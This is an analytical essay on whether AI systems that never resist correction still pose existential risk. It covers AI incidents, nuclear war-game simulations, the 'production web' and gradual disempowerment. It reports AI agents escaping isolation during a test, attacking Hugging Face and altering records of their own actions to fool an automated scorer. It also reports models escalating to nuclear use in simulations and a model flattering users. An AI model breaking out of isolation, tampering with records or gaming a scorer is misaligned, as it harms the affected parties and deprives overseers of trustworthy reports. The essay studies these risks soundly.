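According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but the company found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or datasets. By the time of the announcement, it had closed the original weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. To understand the attack, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work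 because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days.

| Incident | The act | Who noticed, and when | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Seconds, in July 2025 | Lemkin, after the deletion | Lemkin restored an earlier version |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI, by 12 August; Services Australia, on 11 September | Under way on 14 September |
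| Hugging Face | Mainly 8 to 13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July; OpenAI, on 19 and 20 July | Main repairs complete by 16 July |

The agents in the Hugging Face attack also altered records of their own actions. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the incident, found that the agents were mainly trying to convince an automated scorer that they had solved their tasks honestly. If they only aimed to get a better score, not to avoid shutdown or retraining, even the strong version of the assumption would allow altering the records. The altered records would still make the agents' behaviour harder for people to notice.

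These incidents are good evidence that people can take days or months to notice what an AI system has done. In its report, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The incidents are much weaker evidence that a single act could be catastrophic. An earlier version of the database existed, and Hugging Face could replace its credentials. Nobody can make a stolen dataset secret again, but a company can survive that loss. To find a case in which a single mistake might leave no chance to recover, we have to look at more dangerous systems.

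### Simulated nuclear crises

Wiener thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine couldn't learn from experience, because fighting enough nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. Military technology would also change too quickly for the lessons to stay useful, so its designers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules at the cost of the country's survival.

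An obedient machine would stop when told to, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, so leaders who receive a warning have only minutes to decide what to do. In Christiano's terms, ρ is enormous here and there is no safe way to collect the data.

In an early experiment, published in 2024 as *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues studied how language models behave in simulated crises. In each simulation, eight copies of one model played the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 turns. They could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. Some simulations began peacefully, and others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

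All five models in the experiment escalated at times, often suddenly and unpredictably. They tended to build up weapons, and in rare cases used nuclear ones. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the extra training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. The results are now mostly of historical interest because the models are so old.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more detailed experiment in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, two at a time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose both a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action didn't have to match, so a model could promise restraint while preparing to attack. The possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

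The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons meant for military targets. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. No model chose to surrender or make a concession, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

Payne's simulation included accidents, which could make an action more severe than the one the model chose. In two games, an accident turned a lesser nuclear step by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. GPT-5.2 was also fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when a deadline was near. A model that is cautious in one test may therefore act very differently when only the time limit changes.

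The experiments make it hard to assume that a model's training will give it the strong aversion to nuclear weapons that human leaders have shown since 1945. There are good reasons not to treat the 95% as a forecast, though. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and the models probably knew they were playing a game in which nobody would die. They also had no generals to object, no allies to consult and no population to answer to. Payne doubts that any government will give a machine control of its nuclear weapons, and newer models may behave differently.

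The models in these simulations chose actions because the researchers asked them to, and they didn't resist anyone. A system with real weapons could cause a catastrophe in the same way, without seeking power or wanting to survive.

Governments have started to address this risk. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen two years later, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

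The commitment Bessent described covers all military decisions, so it is broader than the one from 2024, but it is also vaguer. A person could be "involved" by choosing the target, by approving a machine's choice, or by watching a screen and having the power to object. The commitment also does not address AI systems that only supply information, although a leader who has six minutes to respond to a warning will depend heavily on whatever produced it.

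### Can people keep the cost of one act small?

System designers can try to reduce ρ directly with several known methods. They can limit what a system has permission to do, delay its actions so that people have time to cancel them, or require a person to approve anything dangerous. After the database incident, Replit announced that it would automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones. An agent that can reach only a test copy can't destroy the real data.

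This reply is strong because it doesn't require anyone to solve alignment. A bank doesn't need to know why an agent might send $50 million to the wrong account if the agent can't send more than $1,000. The bank also has to limit the total, since 50,000 payments of $1,000 would lose the same amount, but that is an ordinary accounting control. Most AI systems will never need to control anything that could kill millions of people, and their owners can keep them from doing so.

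The weakness of permissions is that ρ depends on what a system *can* do, and its owner may be wrong about that. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face and gave them no direct internet access, but they got out by exploiting a flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Under their official permissions, the worst they could have done was fail a test. The better a system is at finding such flaws, the less its owner can learn from its official permissions about what it can actually do.

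A delay before an action becomes final gives people time to catch a mistake. If a company keeps deleted files for 30 days before erasing them, a deletion does little harm as long as someone notices within that time. The Medicare breach took longer than that to come to light. Delays can also be harmful when speed matters. A country that waits an hour to respond to a missile attack may lose the ability to respond, and a company that waits a day to block a hacker may lose its data. Hugging Face needed AI to keep up with the agents attacking it, and it has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a person within minutes. If rivals shorten their delays to keep up with each other, each becomes more exposed to its own systems' mistakes.

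Human approval makes a disaster less likely but no less severe. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 irreversible actions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being catastrophically wrong. Without review, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10%. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten bad recommendations, the chance falls to about 1%, which may still be too high if the catastrophe would be permanent. The reviewer may also become less careful after approving hundreds of good recommendations, or rely on a summary from the system that made the mistake.

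People can catch a machine's mistake in time. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that a real attack would involve far more than five, and reported a false alarm. The system had in fact mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches. But Petrov had a few minutes to think, and he had a reason to doubt the system that did not depend on its data. A person who has to approve decisions faster than that, using only the machine's own data, would have neither advantage.

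Another approach is to find misaligned systems before they can do anything irreversible. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers of early human-level AI combine about six largely independent checks. These include examining a model's internal workings, trying to provoke it into bad behaviour, and monitoring it after release. When a check finds a warning sign, the developers look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. Anthropic thinks that if such a system were misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time.

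The no-resistance assumption makes this plan more promising. One risk Anthropic lists is that a misaligned model might actively try to get past the checks. The strong version of the assumption rules this out when the model's aim is to avoid correction. But each time developers retrain a model because it failed a check, they still make it slightly more likely that the next version will pass while misaligned, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. Anthropic also expects the approach to become less reliable for systems that reason much better than people do.

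The Hugging Face attack happened during a test. OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses in public products so that it could measure the most its models could do. Testing for a dangerous ability can give a model its first opportunity to use it, and developers can't undo any harm by returning the model to an earlier stage of training. Better isolation could reduce this risk, but developers would have to get it right before they knew how capable the model was.

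The argument from irreversible harm therefore holds under both versions of the assumption, but very few acts would cause an existential catastrophe. A billion-dollar accident would not, and even a nuclear war might leave enough survivors to rebuild. The act would have to be something like releasing an engineered pandemic that nobody could contain, or starting a war from which civilisation never recovered. The likelihood of such an act depends mainly on which systems can access the weapons needed, either because people gave them access or because nobody realised they could gain it on their own.

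## Systems that are too costly to switch off

In other threat models, people have years to act, rather than the minutes a leader has after a nuclear warning. They know what is wrong with a system, and it would stop immediately if told to, but they never tell it to because they would lose too much. Assuming that systems never resist correction doesn't directly help here, because the step that fails is the human decision to act.

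The main published example is the "production web", a story in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means many companies and AI systems share power, instead of one system taking over.

### The production web, step by step

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Technology companies use it to build software that recommends business decisions, and managers soon find that the software can run their teams directly.
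2. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so the software spreads to nearly every industry.
3. Mostly automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities start trading with one another. Together they can make almost anything without outside help, and within a few years software and robots have replaced nearly all their workers, who get generous retirement packages.
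4. Goods become cheap and plentiful. The companies stop using ordinary banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the paper trail they need for audits.
5. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just appeasing it. Nobody can prove harm in court, because competition law looks at consumer welfare and consumers are doing very well.
6. Everyone finally realises that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then their facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for people to stop them.
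7. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, until humanity dies out.

Critch retells the story with some of the roles changed, but the ending is always the same. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the stricter ones have to relax theirs or lose importance. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even if different people lead at different times and someone wanders off before rejoining the others. In the production web, competition keeps everyone moving in the same direction, so shutting down one system or company may change very little.

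In a faster version, the "flash economy", a company releases free bargaining software to get people to use its new digital currency. Developers use the software to create decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that make deals and take a share of the profits. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. One builds free houses, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year.

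Three DAOs then begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day. If none ran out of materials, one factory could become about 60 million in ten days. A government that took two weeks to decide would therefore have far more factories to shut down than one that acted on the first day.

### Which parts depend on resistance

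Of the three obstacles in step 6, only the defences involve resistance. Facilities can be everywhere, and people can depend on them for food, without any system disobeying an order. Some defences are also compatible with systems never resisting correction. The DAOs in the flash economy fortify their factories against one another in case of war, but a factory that keeps out a rival's robots could still let in an inspector with a shutdown order.

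Other details do conflict with the strong version of the assumption. Homeowners receive free cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation, and DAOs choose news stories that make the DAO economy look good. The weak version allows both, but the strong version rules them out if their purpose is to prevent an order to stop. It would still let a DAO give away houses to increase trade, and the new owners might be just as reluctant to vote against the DAO.

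The version with automated banks depends least on AI systems resisting correction. In it, some people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but the governments see no way to do this without a civil war against the companies and the people who rely on them to survive. Even if the companies' systems never resist correction, those people still depend on the companies, so a government that ordered the shutdown would cut off its own citizens' food.

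A DAO may also have no owner or manager, and then it's unclear who is entitled to stop it. The assumption that misaligned systems never resist correction only covers orders from people entitled to give them. A legislature could settle by law who can stop a DAO, but its members would first have to agree on that law.

Critics of the story have asked why competition would lead to extinction. A company that does what its shareholders want can automate as fully and trade as fast as any other, and its shareholders would want to preserve the oxygen they need to live. The usual reply is that companies that put everything into growth will outcompete those that spend some of their resources on human welfare. But if AI systems never resist correction, shareholders could order any company to change its goals. Whether they would do so depends partly on what happens to a company that changes when its competitors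 don't.

### Why no firm stops first

Suppose ten firms each run an AI system that earns its owner 3 but costs every firm 1, including the owner. When all ten run it, each firm gains 3 and loses 10, so it ends up at −7. A firm that stops alone gains nothing and still loses 9 from the other systems, so it ends up at −9. If all ten stopped, every firm would be at 0.

| Other firms running the system | Result if this firm runs it too | Result if this firm stops |
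|---|---|---|
| 9 | −7 | −9 |
| 5 | −3 | −5 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |

A firm's payoff is 2 higher if it keeps its system running, whatever the other firms do. Every manager could understand this table, agree that the systems are harmful and still not switch one off. Better information about the fault or more obedient systems wouldn't change this.

An agreement could help even if some firms didn't join. If four firms stopped together, each would be at −6, better than the −7 they started with. But any one of them could improve its result to −4 by secretly starting again. A fine of more than 2 for running the system would remove that temptation, if somebody could impose it on all ten firms. A regulator could do this within one country, but there may be nobody with the authority to do it across countries, which is why the strict regulators in Critch's story give way.

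Competition makes stopping difficult but not impossible. If a system earned its owner less than 1, the owner would lose by running it and would stop without being asked. Firms that deal with one another for years may also keep an agreement because they want the others to keep it too.

### How delay makes stopping more expensive

Switching off an AI system can also become more disruptive over time. When a company first adopts the system, its staff still know how to do the work and it still has the old equipment. Five years later, those staff may have left and the company may have scrapped the equipment.

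As another illustration, suppose that switching a system off costs 1 on the first day and that this cost grows continuously at 50% a year as skills and fallbacks decay. Switching it off would avoid harm worth 5. After *t* years, the cost is e^(0.5t), and it reaches 5 when

t = ln(5) / 0.5 ≈ 3.2 years

On the first day, stopping would leave people better off by 4. After 3.2 years, it would no longer leave them better off, although the system is no less harmful than before. Doubling the harm to 10 would extend the deadline by only 1.4 years, but halving the growth rate to 25% would double it to 6.4 years. So slowing the loss of skills can extend the deadline more than proving that a system is twice as harmful. If people wait a year for better evidence, they would lose about 65% more by stopping.

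But this calculation can't explain why people would let themselves go extinct. If carrying on would kill everyone, stopping would save everything people have, rather than avoiding a harm of 5, and would be worth almost any loss. People would carry on only if they doubted the danger, couldn't agree on who should bear the losses from stopping, or faced a shutdown about as deadly as carrying on. In Critch's story nobody doubts the danger by the end, so only the other two explanations are possible.

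### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic showed that an AI model can be hard to remove even when it isn't resisting. Anthropic's Claude was the first model on the department's classified networks. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the department refused. An official admitted that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because its competitors were "just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

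President Trump then ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Fortune (2026) reported that the military kept using Claude in its war with Iran in the meantime.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing the model itself takes minutes, but staff then have to disconnect integrations one by one and get any replacement through strict security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. She also worried that people who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes would keep looking for those while the new model made different ones.

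Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes further obstacles. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir, which supplies the Maven platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, had to rebuild parts of its software. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others deliberately delayed. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the two sides would reach a deal before the deadline.

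The work still went faster than that contractor had feared. On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven had moved months earlier. Jeong (2026), citing the BBC in the Korean news site iNews24, reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was part of too many systems.

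People caused these delays, not Claude. Many of them thought the order was wasteful, and they might have moved faster if Claude had been dangerous. But they also had good alternatives, and Michael said that some Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. The phase-out therefore shows how hard it is to switch suppliers, and doing without AI altogether would probably be much harder.

### Copies nobody can recall and users who don't want to let go

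The Pentagon had a fairly good idea of where it was using Claude, but a company that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may not know that it has one. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn that American companies are building Chinese open-weight models into their products because they are cheap and work well. Developers can adapt a model, rename it and put it inside another product, which makes it much harder to trace than a piece of equipment.

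The committees' Republican chairmen compare this to Huawei and ZTE. Congress heard a warning about those companies' network equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. In their foreword, the chairmen write that replacing AI models "can take months of work". Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports them as warning that removing the models would take several years and cost billions, but the foreword gives those figures for earlier foreign technology such as Huawei's equipment. The chairmen are also arguing for new restrictions and have reason to stress the danger, so the report is better evidence that tracing is hard than of how long removal would take.

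The foreword also suggests that suppliers may want switching to be expensive. A supplier can make customers dependent on a model even if the model is perfectly obedient. Researchers at a Chinese state academy have described a strategy of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and some developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences.

Users' attachment to an AI system can also make it hard to switch off. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Critics had accused GPT-4o of flattering people, and OpenAI had withdrawn an update that April for making this worse, so part of what users missed may have been a fault. The protests delayed the model's retirement by about six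 months. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite new protests, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

### Do people lose the skills they would need?

The harm from switching off an AI system grows fastest if people forget how to do the work themselves. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen during the examination.

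In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors in Poland did without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of such a loss. It cautions that the study wasn't randomised and covered short periods in a single country, so a change in the patients or the season might explain the result.

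A later trial in Norway didn't find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the number of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

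| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was taken away, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start, once the analysis accounted for differences between patients.

The trial doesn't rule out a small loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The best estimate from Poland was a 31% fall, outside that range, though the two studies counted different things. AI also gave the experienced Norwegian doctors no measurable help, so they may never have come to rely on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after losing the AI, too few to say much about them individually.

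Training with AI may even improve doctors' later work. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better afterwards than doctors who had trained conventionally, but the study used past records from only six doctors.

Together, these studies give little support to the idea that skills decay at close to 50% a year. They also test mild dependence, because the doctors still did the examinations themselves. If a system took over the whole job, people would stop practising, and after twenty years most of those who had ever done it might have retired. No study of AI has run long enough to measure that.

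### Technologies that people did withdraw

Societies have given up technologies they relied on heavily. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once standard in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans, but they damage the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase them out, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it. Like the fine in the example of the ten firms, this made it less attractive to keep making or using CFCs while others stopped.

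Regulators can act much faster when a danger is obvious. In March 2019, they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide within days of its second fatal crash, and American regulators didn't let it carry passengers again for 20 months. Airlines lost a lot of money, but they had other aircraft to fly.

Leaded petrol is a less comforting case. Scientists warned in the 1920s that it could poison people, but the last country to sell it for cars didn't stop until 2021, even though substitutes existed for most of that time. The harm was spread across the whole population, while the oil and car industries would have paid much of the cost of changing.

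These examples count against the claim that people can't withdraw a technology once they depend on it. But in all three, people could replace the dangerous product with something that did nearly the same job. A closer parallel to the production web would be a society that gave up its main source of food or power with nothing ready to replace it, and it is hard to think of one that did so by choice.

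### Fallbacks and retained skills

If the difficulty of switching off a system depends on whether it has a substitute, people can prepare one in advance. The simplest fallback is a second AI supplier. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whichever company made it, and the department now uses several. That makes it easier to drop one, but it doesn't help much if all the models have the same fault.

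A fallback that doesn't use AI avoids this problem and will usually be slower, but it doesn't have to match the system it replaces. A water company that treats 100 million litres a day with AI might manage only 30 million by hand. That would be a disaster for farms and factories, but it could keep everyone alive while engineers fixed the fault.

People also have to test a fallback, because the manual may describe pumps that the company sold years ago, and the one employee who understood it may have moved away. If the company runs the plant by hand one weekend every few months, staff keep their skills and managers learn what stopping would cost. In the earlier calculation, if regular practice held the growth in that cost to 10% a year rather than 50%, stopping would remain worthwhile for about 16 years instead of 3.2.

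Lost skills can sometimes come back. The US Naval Academy largely dropped navigation by the stars in the late 1990s because satellite navigation made it seem unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or attack the satellites. Bringing it back was fairly easy because books and experienced navigators still existed. A skill that nobody had practised for two generations would be much harder to restore.

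The main weakness of fallbacks is again their cost, since a competitor that skips them saves money. The ten firms would have the same reason to cut their practice weekends as they have to keep their systems running. A regulator can require them all to practise, as aviation authorities require pilots to train for engine failures. The firms could also agree on a practice weekend much more easily than on a permanent shutdown, since none of them would have to give up its system.

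Preparation is more useful if the system never resists correction. People could retrain the system to remove the fault, or run it at half capacity while they rebuilt the alternative, so they would rarely have to choose between running it as it is and switching it off completely. They could even tell it to train its human replacements. They could also practise switching it off without worrying that it would exploit the interruption to protect itself. Preparation would not be enough if nobody knew how to fix the fault, or if the corrected system earned less and its owner couldn't afford to use it while competitors kept the faulty one.

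Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing over decisions doesn't permanently disempower people as long as they can take those decisions back, have alternatives and have institutions able to change the arrangement. The production web leads to a permanent loss only if all three disappear, and its well-defended facilities help remove them. Without those facilities, Critch's story is *weakened* under both versions of the assumption. It is weakened slightly more under the strong version, which also rules out the gifts and selective news if they are meant to prevent a shutdown.

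The narrower argument, that people may knowingly keep a harmful system running because they depend on it, *stands* under both. This dependence could easily cause years of avoidable harm. It would lead to an existential catastrophe only if stopping the system became about as deadly as keeping it running, or if people failed to agree to stop it even when their survival was at stake. The first is most plausible if AI systems come to run food, water and power everywhere and nobody has kept another way to provide them.

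## Gradual loss of human influence over institutions

The production web becomes hard to stop because people depend on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) instead considers what happens when institutions depend less on people. It argues that companies, governments and cultures serve people largely because they need them, and that this need will shrink as AI takes over human work. People could then lose control of their future even if no AI system sought power and every system did what its owner asked.

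Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them doing so. One is deliberate action, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is their reliance on human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both become weaker, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
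4. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Institutions affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed protects people more than voting does. Even a dictator, for example, needs people to staff the police. This protection is easy to overlook because every state and economy so far has needed people.

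### How institutions could stop needing people

In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60% of the economy for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Wages give people money to buy what they want and a reason to produce what others want. If AI does the work instead, most people lose their main source of income and their main way of influencing what the economy produces. This may begin before AI can do the work, since students and employers have little reason to invest in skills that AI might soon replace.

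Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose a family's savings grow by 5% a year while the economy grows by 30%. After 20 years, the family is more than two and a half times as rich, but its share of the economy has shrunk by a factor of about 70. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

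States rely on people for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for officials who apply the law with some discretion. Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue by taxing people's work, and it neglects schools and hospitals so badly that workers' taxable earnings fall by a quarter. It would lose 20% of its revenue. If taxes on work supplied only 4% of its revenue, the same neglect would cost it 1%.

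*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares this loss of influence to what happens in states that live off oil, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It describes most of their citizens as living in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two countries instead show that a government can look after its people fairly well and still give them little say. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. That fits the paper's advice to pass taxes on AI use before governments lose their reason to serve citizens.

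The argument about culture is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues describe ideas and customs as spreading from person to person. Harmful ones do spread, but an ideology that ruined everyone who held it used to die out with them. If AI systems can create and pass on ideas, an ideology could survive without human followers. A small example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

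### How one loss weakens the other defences

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to repair another only moves the problem. If wages disappeared, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the government's payments while it no longer depended on their taxes, so it would gain power over them just as it lost its reason to respond to them. Similarly, a state that protected people from manipulative AI content would need new powers over what they read. Giving voters more direct control would make the state more vulnerable to any manipulation of voters.

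Companies can also use the same channels to influence the governments and public that are supposed to constrain them. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies already have a reason to oppose some regulation, and they will have more money to oppose it as their systems replace more workers.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they later use to govern everything else. Its evidence is that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, but researchers still disagree about how large those effects are.

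### The people who want a correction can't order it

Suppose a regional water authority uses an AI system to divide a river's water between towns and data centres. The data centres provide 95% of the authority's income. During a drought, the system keeps them running and cuts the towns' supply to four hours a day. Residents notice at once and understand why. The system would accept new instructions the same afternoon.

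Suppose an AI system that never resists correction runs a public utility authority, which gets most of its revenue from data centres. Only the authority's board is entitled to instruct the system, and the board is satisfied, even if residents are not. The authority loses almost nothing if residents refuse to pay their bills, and it has no human staff who might go on strike or quietly open a valve. Residents can appeal to the government, but it also gets most of its revenue from the data centres.

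So correction fails here at the decision to act, because the authority doesn't want to stop and nobody can make it. In the previous cases, the people in charge missed the fault, ran out of time or couldn't accept the consequences of stopping. The water system may not even be misaligned, since it does what the authority intends. Assuming that systems never resist correction doesn't ensure that the people entitled to order a correction will act on anyone else's behalf.

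### Smaller harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also expects catastrophe to develop gradually, but her account ends in collapse. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that harms usually classed as ethical or social problems can build up until they pass a critical threshold. In the usual "decisive" view, a single event destroys humanity or its prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, holds that a true existential catastrophe must be a decisive moment.

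The main scenario in *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Together these make society less resilient, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Suppose a country can repair 10 units of damage a year and five kinds of harm each cause 1.9 units, so it repairs everything. If each harm grows to 2.1 units, none of them looks much worse, but half a unit now goes unrepaired every year. After 20 years, the backlog equals a full year's repairs, and a war or a pandemic may add more damage than the country can cope with.

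Assuming that AI systems never resist correction helps a little, because correcting each faulty system reduces the total harm. But someone has to recognize that the total matters, and many of these harms come from people who deliberately use AI to spy or deceive, so the hypothesis hardly depends on resistance. Its weak point is the claim that the harm would be irreversible. As with a cascade of failures, that claim needs a separate argument for why the survivors couldn't rebuild.

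### Could aligned AI and shared ownership prevent it?

The researcher Tom Davidson raised several objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, and Kulveit and some of his co-authors replied. Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages. But he argues that if AI systems earn nothing either, all income goes to the people who own land, companies and computers. AI could invest their money for them. If AI systems did earn wages, a government could tax them at more than 50% and share out the proceeds. It could also require everyone to invest their share and live on the returns, so that nobody's income depended on a new political decision each year.

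Kulveit answered that it is hard to own a share of everything when the economy is changing so fast. His paper cites the English landowners who lost power to industrialists despite starting out much richer. Property also lasts only as long as a state protects it. Davidson pointed out that property already depends on the state in this way. A co-author of Kulveit's replied that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. That reply seems right, because shared ownership could replace people's wages but not the power they get from being able to withhold their work.

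Davidson also expects people with money to keep control of culture, because they will still choose what to watch and read. Kulveit objected that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it can influence those choices. Davidson replied that people will own the AI systems that produce it. But an owner who earns money from clicks may not care how the content affects its audience.

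Davidson also objects that the process is slow enough for people to study it as it happens and respond with the help of capable AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose responses such as measuring how many major decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight and limiting what AI systems may own. They warn that the more such rules cost, the more companies will try to get around them, and that a country that adopts them alone may fall behind.

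Davidson then tried to make the best case against his own view. In his story, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers who prefer flattering advice to warnings. Sellers stop offering truthful advice on some subjects because it makes them look bad, and people adopt ideologies that justify handing over more control. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still doubted that culture would change so much. The story is consistent with the strong version of the no-resistance assumption, because these systems flatter people to please them, not to escape correction.

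### Away from everyone, or to a few people?

Davidson finds it much easier to imagine most people losing power than everyone losing it. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. They could ask truthful AI systems where events were heading, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

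Kulveit replied that the people formally in charge often serve their institution more than they control it. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. If a government's AI systems served the institution rather than its leaders, the leaders might just approve whatever the systems proposed. One of his co-authors added that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that keeps them rich and powerful for a century before their AI takes over.

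A commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne after defying Parliament. The example is also weak because the kings' power went to other people. It shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but not that humans as a whole can lose power.

### Conflict and public resistance

Jedlička criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster with little opposition. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse. History suggests that people fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

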